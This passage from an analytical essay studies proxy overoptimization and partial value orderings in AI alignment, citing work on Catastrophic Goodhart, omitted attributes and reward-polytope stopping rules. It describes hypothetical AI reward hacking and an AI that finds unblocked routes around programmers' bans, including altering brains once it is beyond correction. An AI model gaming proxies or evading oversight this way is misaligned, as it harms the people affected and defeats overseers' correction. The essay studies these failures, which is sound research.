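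Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, behaves differently. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the coefficient for a pair with correlation parameter ρ and ν degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails:

2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For three degrees of freedom, this comes to 67 percent at a correlation of 0.9, 31 percent at 0.5, and 12 percent even at zero. According to *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, the coefficient is positive at every correlation above −1, and in general the correlation does not determine it.

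The reason is that one can build a Student pair by multiplying a normal pair by a shared random factor. The most extreme options mostly have a large factor, which pushes both values outwards. Something similar would hold if the options differed mainly in scale, with some providing a hundred times as much of everything as others. Any reasonable weighting would then pick one of the largest.

Tail dependence doesn't make the average gap small, though. At a correlation of 0.9, the winning option's score on the second function is still, on average, a tenth lower than its score on the first, and heavy tails make the winning score much higher. With three degrees of freedom, the best of 1,000 options is about 8 standard deviations above the mean, so the average gap is 0.8 rather than 0.32. The two functions rank the same option first more often, but when they don't, the difference can be very large.

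### When the difference itself has a heavy tail

A shared factor with a heavy tail pulls both functions in the same direction. The outcome is much worse if the difference between them has the heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a proxy that is the sum of the true utility V and an error X. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper studies language models trained on human feedback, where developers penalize KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting policy.

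"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy's scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Such a policy makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose an option scores above t with probability 1/t³, so that scores above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising this to one in a thousand adds more than 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

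The true utility V need not increase. If V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can barely change V's average, even as the proxy's score goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They find the same pattern without a KL penalty, when the optimizer accepts any option whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average V of the accepted options returns to the average V of all options, because almost every accepted option passed the threshold due to a huge error.

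If X is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, enough optimization instead makes V as high as one likes. This result depends on independence, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except where V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. But a high proxy score is much more likely to come from the error than from a high V, so hard selection returns mediocre options. (They put the limit of V at zero, but it should be 1, since a high threshold favours the top of that interval.) Two admissible functions could be related this way if they agreed exactly on outstanding outcomes and disagreed about ordinary ones.

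Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, both small by current standards. On 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, the rewards from the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal. They then searched directly for strings with a high reward. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would give a policy more than 13 nats of divergence and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests light-tailed errors, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. The theorem about heavy tails proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not produce them.

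*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* estimates how selective an optimizer can safely be. If the measure's errors have a power-law tail, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. The limit is then the top 49 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99. If the errors are normal, the limit at 0.99 is around one option in 50 billion. These estimates assume that the error is independent of the goal. The same correlation, measured on ordinary options, can therefore allow almost unlimited optimization or hardly any, depending on how the errors are distributed.

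That work judges a measure by whether it still correlates with the goal among the selected options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this can be too pessimistic. They drop the assumption of independence and let the goal and the difference follow a joint normal distribution, with variances a and b and covariance c, where a is larger than b. When an optimizer accepts only options with a measure above m, the correlation among the accepted options goes to zero as m rises. Yet the average goal grows in proportion to m:

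average goal ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They call this case benign. It includes the two functions with correlation 0.9 above, whose rankings of the top options increasingly differ, although both functions give those options high values.

Their other example is malign. The goal G follows an exponential distribution, and the difference has a power-law tail but tends to be large where G is small. Selecting for a high measure then drives G towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes this happen faster. If the chance that the difference exceeds x is 1/x², options with a difference above 10 have an average G of 1/100, and if the chance is 1/x³, the average is 1/1000. G falls because large differences go with small values of G, and knowing how heavy the tail is would not reveal that link.

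In the two-goods example, two admissible functions of the same values cannot be related this badly. The difference between the values at w = 0.6 and w = 0.4 is 0.2(x − y), which can have a heavy upper tail only if x does. But then the function with w = 0.4 also has a heavy tail, and it always gives an outcome at least two thirds of the value that the other function gives it. A catastrophe in the sense of Kwa and colleagues requires something whose value grows without limit under one admissible function and stays close to zero under another, which would be a disagreement about what has value, not just about weights.

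### Values that one function leaves out

Stuart Russell (2014) described this kind of case in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

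Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the remark into a theorem. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and people want more of each. A continuous cost function that rises with every attribute limits which states are feasible. An optimizer maximizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. They prove that if the optimization converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

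Suppose an attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum in the final state. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Using them to increase an attribute that the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not at its maximum in the final state.

Curvature does not protect against an optimizer that ignores the second good (w = 1), which ends at (R, 0) on the quarter circle just as it does on the straight line. The function with w = 0.4 assigns this outcome 0.4R out of a possible 0.72R, a loss of 45 percent, compared with 7.7 percent when the optimizer had w = 0.6. This supports Katja Grace's reply to Yudkowsky that removing a component of value is a rather specific error. It also shows why that error is so much worse than a wrong weight.

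Leaving out the second good, however, contradicts the original ordering instead of filling its gaps. Every admissible function assigns at most 0.6R to (R, 0) and 0.71R to the balanced point (0.71R, 0.71R) on the same quarter circle, so the original ordering already rejects (R, 0) and no completion would select it. The theorem bears on the six-step argument only if some admissible functions ignore an attribute that others value. This seems quite possible for the Pareto ordering of a group, whose members may care about different things. If the admissible weights run from 0 to 1, the loss can be total on the quarter circle, as on the straight line.

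Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. In their simulation, as the recommender optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy gives the same pattern. If no amount can go below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 of each attribute, while the proxy's optimum has about 7.1 of each of its two attributes and none of the others, for a total of about 14.

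They also ask when leaving an attribute out of the proxy can lower utility without limit. Their condition is that, for every utility level, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set when the lower limits on attributes are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

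One way to satisfy the condition uses what they call sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of cost. If cost and utility are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and each attribute's cost always rises at no less than some minimum rate, the condition holds when each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as its amount grows. Either diminishing returns or rising marginal costs can produce this fall. These same features kept the loss from a wrong weight small, because they stop an optimizer that counts both goods from specializing. But when the optimizer ignores one good, each extra unit of the other takes more of the ignored good and is worth less.

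In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm. Suppose the true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither amount can be negative, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), but maximizing the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), which has a utility of 4.25. This is worse than starting at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, because y can't fall below zero.

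The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with a function that maps it into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. Compactness then fails, even though the proxy still leads to the same states.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Together with the theorem about unmentioned attributes, this implies that the proxy's optimum is not the true optimum. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. In the example, both conditions hold from the starting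 state (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds from (2, 2).

These conditions suit partial values better because they depend on how states rank, not on amounts of utility. Neth notes that the order behind Actual Balance need not even be complete. Suppose the true values in the example are the partial ordering given by weights w on the first coordinate from 0.4 to 0.6. Going from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) is worse by every admissible function. But the ordering does not rank (4.25, 0) against (2, 2), because (4.25, 0) is worth 2.55 at w = 0.6 and 1.7 at w = 0.4, while (2, 2) is worth 2 at both. Going from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0) is therefore a slight improvement only for someone who has already settled on weights near one half.

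Neth's results also concern only where the optimization ends, not how soon the harm begins. Neth mentions proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly, and sets them aside as a different kind. The six-step argument is about those proxies, so neither Balance condition establishes how much value a tie-break loses.

### Angles and corners in reinforcement learning

Karwowski and colleagues do cover wrong weights, in reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. For any policy, one can list how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The lists that policies can achieve form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and every reward function reaches its maximum at a corner. So flat edges like the budget line are normal in this setting.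 But a polytope with very many corners close together can still resemble a curved body, and switching from one corner to the next then changes little.

An optimizer starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and continue along it, and the true reward may then fall. This can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so a decline becomes more likely as optimization continues.

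The two-goods example fits this account. The directions of w = 0.55 and w = 0.4 are 17 degrees apart, while the first is only about 6 degrees from the perpendicular to the budget line. That is why the value at w = 0.4 fell once the search with w = 0.55 had to move along the line.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such declines are in randomly generated environments, including grid worlds and tree-shaped ones. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies, from very similar to very different. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. The drop tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, with a correlation of 0.29, but the number of states made no significant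 difference. These frequencies describe random rewards, and people's values are not random. The true reward can also stay well below its optimum without ever declining. Even so, the result counts against the idea that strong pressure on a wrong proxy nearly always backfires.

The explanation also leads to a stopping rule. If the true reward is unknown but its angle to the proxy is known to be at most θ, the optimizer stops as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times the length of the part of the proxy's reward vector that affects how policies rank. Continuing past that point would lower at least one reward function within the permitted angle. In the two-goods example, an optimizer that starts from nothing with w = 0.55 and θ = 17° would stop on reaching the budget line, at (0.55R, 0.45R). This is worth 0.49R at w = 0.4, compared with 0.4R for continuing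 to the end.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up a good deal of true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 percent in the random environments to 44 percent in a grid world with a cliff. Because the rule protects against the worst case, it stops when further optimization would still increase reward under most of the reward functions within the permitted angle. The same rule can be applied with admissible functions as the permitted rewards. The optimizer then stops where going further would begin to lower some of them, even though most may still be rising.

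The table compares the main conditions. Percentages are shares of the available value as measured at w = 0.4.

| Options and values | Result of strong optimization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Straight budget line, equal prices, linear values | w = 0.6 and w = 0.4 lead to opposite ends | Large: 33% |
| One function ignores a good that the other values | The ignored good falls to its minimum, even on a curved budget | Large: 45% on the quarter circle |
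| Independent difference with a much heavier tail than the other function | The other function gains nothing | Large, and grows without limit |
| Quarter-circle budget, or square-root values on a straight line | Both optima contain a good deal of each good | Small: 7.7% |
| Logarithmic values on a straight line | Budget shares of 60/40 and 40/60 | Small: equal to an 8% smaller budget, at any R |
| Normal distributions with correlation 0.9 | Both functions keep gaining | Small: 0.49 standard deviations at a million options |
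| Straight line with a price ratio outside 2/3 to 1.5 | Every admissible weight leads to the same end | None |

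## The case that choosing among unranked outcomes loses nothing

All the losses calculated so far use one admissible function to judge an outcome that a different function selected. If the optimizer brings about (R, 0) on the straight budget line, the function with w = 0.4 assigns this outcome 0.2R less than (0, R). But the function with w = 0.6 assigns it 0.2R more, and nothing in the original values favours the first function over the second. On the permissive view, there is therefore no loss. Its proponents accept that a tie-break decides the outcome, but hold that either option is allowed if the values really do not rank the two, however much the options differ.

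### Best options and maximal options

The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes between a best option and a maximal one. A best option is at least as good as every feasible alternative. A maximal, or undominated, option is one that is not worse than any feasible alternative. Every maximal option is also a best one if the ranking is complete, but if the ranking has gaps, there may be no best option. In the two-goods example, every point on the straight budget line is maximal and none is best.

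If a justified choice requires a best option, nobody can justify a choice between unranked outcomes. The usual reply is the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. When the piles are identical, both are best, so the ass can justify eating from either even under this requirement. The case is more difficult when the piles differ and the ass can't rank them. Neither pile is then best, but both are maximal, meaning that no other option is better. Starving is not maximal, because it is worse than eating from either pile. Sen points out that we may have to choose whether or not we have finished judging. In *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome adds that the ass died from a failure of rationality, since rationality never required it to wait for a reason.

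Broome also shows that the permissive view requires few assumptions. Suppose the goodness of two options settles what one ought to do. One ought to choose an option if and only if it is better than the other, and an option is permissible unless one ought to choose the other. So if neither is better, both are permissible. This argument doesn't depend on how much the options differ, so it can be permissible to choose either of two careers even if they may lead to very different lives.

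Anders Herlitz is more sceptical in his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz. He thinks that being maximal justifies a choice less strongly than being best, and he uses a stricter test. An option fails it if, on every way of making the values precise, some alternative is better, even if the alternative differs each time. For example, the only options might be (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4.9, 4.9). At every admissible weight, one of the first two is worth at least 5, so the compromise fails the test, even though neither alternative is better than it at every weight. But the completion that multiplies an option's values at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 selects the compromise, which scores 24.01 against 24 for each extreme. That choice has some merit, because the compromise is worth 4.9 at every weight, while either extreme could be worth only 4. An optimizer that uses a single admissible weight avoids the dispute,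 since its choice is best at that weight.

### What an undominated optimum guarantees

The main formal support for the permissive view is the earlier result that a completion's optimum is always undominated, so a critic can never name a feasible alternative that is better than it by every admissible function.

An ordinary Goodhart failure can produce an outcome that everyone considers worse than a feasible alternative. In the content recommender that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, optimizing the proxy yields about 7.1 of each of the two attributes it counts and none of the two it omits, although 5 of each of the four was feasible. People who disagree about how much the four attributes matter would still agree that the balanced state was better, provided they all give the two omitted attributes at least 30 percent of the total weight.

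This weakens the analogy between filling gaps and extremal Goodhart. When an optimizer with w = 0.55 searched harder, the value of its choice at w = 0.4 rose and then fell, which looks like a Goodhart curve. But each time a longer search changed the optimizer's choice, the new choice was better at w = 0.55, so the ordering never ranked the old choice above it. The analogy holds if we treat one admissible function as the goal, but not for the partial ordering as a whole, under which searching harder never leads to an outcome ranked below the earlier one.

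All of this assumes that the admissible set is right. Suppose people also care about a third good, z, which none of the functions includes. Their true values are wx + (1 − w)y + 0.5z, with w from 0.4 to 0.6 as before, and the feasible set is x² + y² + z² ≤ R². An optimizer that uses w = 0.6 and ignores z ends at about (0.83R, 0.55R, 0), which is worth at most 0.72R by anyone's true values. Equal amounts of all three goods would be worth 0.87R to everyone. The optimum is undominated in the developers' ordering, but everyone affected would reject it. So the difference from Goodhart's law disappears when every function in the set omits the same thing.

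Admitting too many functions can also remove the guarantee. Suppose developers allow all weights from 0 to 1, although people's real values span only 0.4 to 0.6, and the tie-break selects 0.9. On the quarter-circle budget without the third good, this leads to about (0.99R, 0.11R), but (0.83R, 0.55R) is better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The wider set permits completions that contradict people's real values, even though it looks more cautious because it ranks fewer pairs.

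The guarantee covers only a single choice made with a single completion. Suppose an optimizer with w = 0.42 has to choose between (7.5, 3.5) and (3, 7). It picks (3, 7), which is worth 5.32 against 5.18. Its developers then retrain it on new judgments, which yield w = 0.55, and it is offered (7, 3) in exchange for (3, 7). It accepts, because at the new weight (7, 3) is worth 5.2 and (3, 7) only 4.8. Neither choice went against the ordering, but the optimizer ends up with half a unit less of each good than in the (7.5, 3.5) it first turned down.

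Herlitz raises the same objection to choosing any maximal option, and asks which tie-breaks would avoid it. In his example, a Chablis is more enjoyable than a Pinot Grigio, but a Bordeaux is unranked against both. Suppose we break ties by how environmentally friendly the production is, and the Pinot Grigio does best on that measure and the Chablis worst. Then the Pinot Grigio beats the Bordeaux, the Bordeaux beats the Chablis, and the Chablis beats the Pinot Grigio on enjoyment. A tie-break that settles how light, refreshing wines compare with rich ones avoids this circle. A fixed weight on two goods is a tie-break of this kind, so it does better than a new arbitrary pick for each choice, as long as nobody changes the weight partway through.

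### Whether the size of the disagreement has any meaning

A defender of the permissive view can also challenge the claim that the functions disagree most at the extremes. Doubling all of a utility function's values leaves its ranking unchanged, but it can change where two functions disagree most. Suppose we measure how much the functions with w = 0.6 and w = 0.4 disagree about an outcome by the difference between the values they give it. On the straight budget line, the difference is 0.2R at both ends and zero in the middle. If we double the values of the w = 0.4 function, the difference becomes 0.2R at (R, 0), 0.5R in the middle and 0.8R at (0, R), so (R, 0) goes from being one of the two points of greatest disagreement to being the point of least disagreement.

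This is a version of an old dispute in economics, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to 1953. Some economists thought utility measured welfare on a scale that allows comparisons between people, while others thought it represented only each person's own ranking. On the second view, "where they diverge most" has no meaning unless someone supplies a common scale.

Whether the disagreement even grows with R can depend on the scale. If we replace every value v by v/(1 + v), every function still ranks all outcomes as before. But the gap between the two ends of the budget line, measured at w = 0.4, now shrinks from 0.09 at R = 1 to 0.06 at R = 10 and less than 0.001 at R = 1,000. If the functions also rank gambles, however, this replacement changes some of those rankings. In that case, standard utility theory fixes each function except for its zero point and unit. We could meaningfully say that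 one function's gap at R = 1,000 is a hundred times its gap at R = 10, but not that its gap at R = 1,000 is larger than another function's.

The compensation needed avoids the difficulty because it is measured in amounts of goods. It is the amount of the second good that must be added to (0, R) before every admissible function ranks the result above (R, 0). The function with w = 0.6 requires the most. It assigns 0.6R to (R, 0) and 0.4y to (0, y), so y must exceed 1.5R, which means adding more than 0.5R of the second good. Any rescaling that preserves each function's rankings leaves this threshold unchanged. The threshold is 5 units for R = 10 and 500 units for R = 1,000, so the gap widens with R even when it is measured using only the functions' rankings.

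The amount needed depends on which good we add. If we added the first good instead of the second, R/3 units would be enough. If we added equal amounts of both, we would need 0.2R of each, as calculated earlier. All three amounts are proportional to R, so the conclusion is the same whichever we add. But if the admissible weights ran from 0 to 1, no amount of the second good would be enough, because the function with w = 1 gives it no value.

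Broome describes a similar measure using a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose during the war between staying in France with his mother and leaving to join the Free French forces. If staying remains the same while leaving gradually improves, with safer travel and a more useful role, leaving goes from definitely worse to definitely better, passing through a zone where it is neither. The compensation needed is the distance from an option's position in this zone to the zone's upper end.

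Compensation gives the growing disagreement a meaning, but it doesn't show that the disagreement matters. On the quarter-circle budget, the optimum for w = 0.4 needs only about 8 percent more of both goods before every admissible function ranks it above the optimum for w = 0.6, compared with 50 percent on the straight line. With logarithmic values on a straight line, the figure is again about 8 percent at any R, so the quantity of extra goods grows with R while the gain in value stays the same. Someone who says that the larger shortfall matters more relies on a further judgment about what additional goods are worth. A defender of the permissive view can accept all these numbers and interpret them as measures of freedom, since a wider gap means that the values leave more open to choice.

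### What an unranked pair may conceal

A wide gap can mean freedom or danger, depending on why the values do not rank the pair. Suppose one weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is correct, but we don't know which. If it is 0.4, an optimizer that brings about (R, 0) has lost a third of the available value, even if no one ever finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who knows too little to rank the options may also know too little to make a justified choice.

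The tie-break does not necessarily cause this loss. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are equally likely to be correct, every point on the straight budget line has an expected value of R/2, so no tie-break does better than another. Someone who knew the weight could get 0.55R on average. Not knowing it therefore loses 0.05R, and finding it out becomes worth more effort as R grows. On the quarter circle, the tie-break can itself be a mistake, because the balanced point has an expected value of 0.71R, compared with 0.69R for the optimum at w = 0.6.

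If "better" is vague, (R, 0) involves a large loss on some ways of making the word precise and is the best outcome available on others. There is no fact about which way is right, so it is neither true nor false that the optimizer has lost a third of the value. Broome concludes that both choices are borderline permissible, just as a man with thinning hair may be borderline bald. This is weaker than the permissive view's claim that either option is simply allowed.

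Broome's account also explains what went wrong with the retrained optimizer. It first chose (3, 7) over (7.5, 3.5), which was wrong at every weight above about 0.44. It then chose (7, 3) over (3, 7), which was wrong at every weight below 0.5. So however "better" is made precise, at least one of the choices was wrong, even if nothing settles which. Ruth Chang, in another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz, disagrees that such sequences must involve a mistake. She thinks they are rationally permissible in hard choices, and she objects to the vagueness view because it forbids them.

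Chang's second objection affects the tie-break more directly. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. But if someone can't rank a career in investment banking against one in interior design, stipulating that banking is better leaves open how the two compare. Proponents of vagueness have replied that we feel uneasy about such stipulations because the stakes are high, or because others might have stipulated differently. Chang answers that the same thing happens when a teacher has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, where little is at stake. If she is right, setting w = 0.55 lets the optimizer act but does not settle which outcome is better. Otherwise, choosing a weight may be no more serious than deciding where baldness begins.

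The permissive view is most convincing if the outcomes are truly incomparable or on a par, because there is then no hidden fact about which is better, and the optimizer cannot lose value by choosing the wrong one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chang holds that a choice must be justified by a positive relation between the options. Parity is such a relation, so either option is fine. If the options are incomparable, no such relation exists, and she concludes that an objectively rational choice is impossible. Joseph Raz is more permissive, because he thinks there can still be good reasons for each of two incomparable options.

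An unguided choice can still matter to the people it affects. Chang believes that when reasons run out, a person can commit to one of the options and so give herself a new reason to pursue it. Someone who commits to life as a musician is doing more than choosing at random. But a weight that emerged from noisy training data does not reflect anyone's commitment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI system with complete preferences might steer people towards certain careers or social structures before they have formed a preference. A person may be free to choose either career without anyone else being entitled to choose for her.

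Sen notes that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it, which suggests a way to include this worry in the ordering. If they do, "she became a lawyer by her own choice" and "the system made her a lawyer" are different outcomes, and her values may well rank the first higher. A completion based only on careers would leave out that ranking, and its optimum could be dominated once we describe the outcomes properly. This objection holds even if neither career is better than the other.

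Disagreement between people is the hardest case for the permissive view. Suppose one person values outcomes with w = 0.4 and another with w = 0.6. Each has a complete ranking, and only their joint Pareto ordering has gaps. If the optimizer brings about (R, 0), the first person gets an outcome she values at 0.4R when she could have had one she values at 0.6R. She has definitely lost something by her own standards, and the other person's gain does not help her. The Pareto ordering leaves the two outcomes unranked only because it does not weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The compensation needed shows how much more the optimizer would have had to provide for both people to accept the change, but she does not receive that compensation.

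### Worse than the status quo

An optimum that no feasible option dominates can still be worse than the status quo according to some admissible functions. Suppose the optimizer starts from (0.45R, 0.45R), which is worth 0.45R at every weight, and replaces it with (R, 0). The new outcome is worth 0.6R at w = 0.6 but only 0.4R at w = 0.4. Any point on the budget line that spends between a quarter and three quarters of the budget on the first good would have been an improvement according to every admissible function, but the optimizer chose (R, 0) because its completion gave that outcome a higher score.

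On the permissive view this is still allowed, since the status quo is not better than the optimum. That seems reasonable if the two are on a par. There is then no special reason to keep the present situation, unless the values themselves provide one, for example because people have made promises or become attached to what they have. Allowing the change seems much less reasonable if the functions belong to different people. The person with w = 0.4 is worse off than before, and she can point to outcomes that would have benefited everyone. A rule that protects the status quo would forbid the change, though such rules also have drawbacks.

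A large enough increase in the budget can make this problem disappear. Suppose the status quo is the middle of an old budget line, with R₀/2 of each good. Once the new budget R is more than 1.25 times R₀, (R, 0) is better than the status quo at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The person with w = 0.4 would still have preferred (0, R), but she only misses a larger gain. If AI makes far more of everything possible, even an arbitrary choice between extremes might then leave everyone better off than today. This requires every admissible function to give some weight to whatever the optimizer produces, because otherwise no increase in the budget makes up for losing the second good.

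## The case that real systems do not optimize this way

The optimizers in the two-goods example all have a fixed score and pick the highest-scoring outcome they can find. Real AI systems may instead search less, have goals that are easy to satisfy, or follow rules even when breaking them would raise the score. On this view, the mathematics is right, but it describes an ideal maximizer with a very wide range of options. Experiments on language models are relevant because they measure what trained systems do as optimization pressure rises.

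### The maximum of anything over a rich space

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out where this disagreement lies in the comments under Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When an optimizer's preferred option is forbidden, its nearest unblocked strategy is the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover. In the article's example, an AI that maximizes human happiness starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalize this, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every known drug, and it starts looking for a new one. After more bans, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to advertise it. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit, it finds that no penalty covers altering people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

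Bans work no better in the two-goods example. If the developers see that the optimizer with w = 0.55 is heading for (R, 0) and forbid it to spend more than 90 percent of the budget on the first good, it ends at (0.9R, 0.1R). At w = 0.4, that outcome is worth 0.42R, compared with 0.4R for (R, 0). The tie-break still decides which end of the line the outcome is near.

According to Arbital, this problem is foreseeable under three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that it can replace a forbidden option with a similar one. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list every similar option that matters. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, programmers can check every square, so banning the centre leaves no similar move that they overlooked. Third, the AI must lack a full specification of what people value in that domain.

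Christiano found the article basically sensible but drew a different lesson. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximizes X with a penalty for some bad ways of getting X, because that approach looks doomed from the start. He argued that if we can't explicitly define what we want to maximize, we have to build something that doesn't maximize an explicitly defined quantity, and that reasonable developers would see this and work on other designs. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed.

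Yudkowsky also had trouble finding a sharper point of disagreement, but suggested it might be whether advanced agents will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He expected Christiano to disagree and point to approval-directed agents, Christiano's proposal for an AI that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that, once somebody spelled out the architecture, these agents would also maximize over a rich space.

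An approval-directed agent does maximize the overseer's rating, but how rich a space it searches depends on where the candidate actions come from. If the agent considers ten actions that a person might plausibly have suggested, it is close to best-of-n sampling with n = 10. At n = 10, the optimizers with weights 0.45 and 0.55 still agree about a third of the time, and neither gets far from ordinary outcomes. If the agent considers every action it could possibly take, the top-rated one may be something no overseer ever had in mind. Whether agents maximize over a rich space is therefore a matter of degree, and the same design could search a narrow space or a rich one depending on how much computing power its owner uses for the search.

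### Values that saturate and agents that hold back

Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that even very capable AI systems will optimize so hard. On the standard account, a superintelligence with any values at all will optimize intensely. Carlsmith thinks this account relies on assumptions that could each be false. Capable agents may not maximize utility functions. Their values may include constraints on how they act as well as views about which outcomes are good, and such constraints are often hard to fit into a consistent utility function. Their values may also saturate. An AI might get 99 percent of the available utility from a small amount of resources, and need whole galaxies only for the last 1 percent.

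Replacing every value v by v/(1 + v) makes values saturate. This doesn't change which option scores highest, but it does change how much the optimizer will risk for a larger budget. With saturating values, an optimizer whose v is already 99 has 99 percent of the highest possible score, so it would never accept more than a 1 percent chance of losing everything, whatever it stood to gain. An optimizer that maximizes v itself would accept a 90 percent chance of losing everything in return for a 10 percent chance of anything more than ten times as much. Saturating values therefore restrain an AI that would have to gamble to get more resources, but not one that only has to search the options it already has.

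Researchers have also studied how a powerful system might not optimize very hard, under names such as soft optimization and low-impact agents. Carlsmith raises the worry that "less optimized" sounds like another word for "worse". Under partial values, a less optimized outcome need not be worse, since the ordering in the two-goods example does not rank (0.45R, 0.45R) below (R, 0).

Carlsmith's most useful example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. The usual example is a paperclip maximizer, whose values are nothing like ours, and even mild optimization for paperclips produces almost nothing that people value. Carlsmith considers it an open question how strongly the AI with slightly wrong concepts would have to optimize, and in which situations, before it behaved radically differently from a truly helpful, harmless and honest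 AI.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a related step in arguments about AI takeover, the inference that an agent will pursue something to an extreme because it could use more of it. Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow, because agents have several goals and weigh them against each other. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but a catastrophe would require much more than that. As evidence that language models understand this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is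 weak evidence about optimization, because the model was answering a question, and nothing in the conversation selected plans by how fast they would cure cancer.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines systems that reliably bring about some result without searching for ways to do it. A machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and have no tendency to discover strange new ways of tidying. Grace calls such systems weak pseudo-agents and thinks the market may prefer them. If maximizing a slightly wrong utility function has terrible results, customers who can't state their own utility functions will want something that maximizes less. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

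These points concern what a finished system does, but developers still have to produce its reflexes. If they find them by training for a high score, the training itself searches a very rich space of possible policies. The resulting system can behave in the way that happened to score highest even if it does not itself maximize anything. The commercial trend may also count against Grace's case, since Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse.

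### Generated faces

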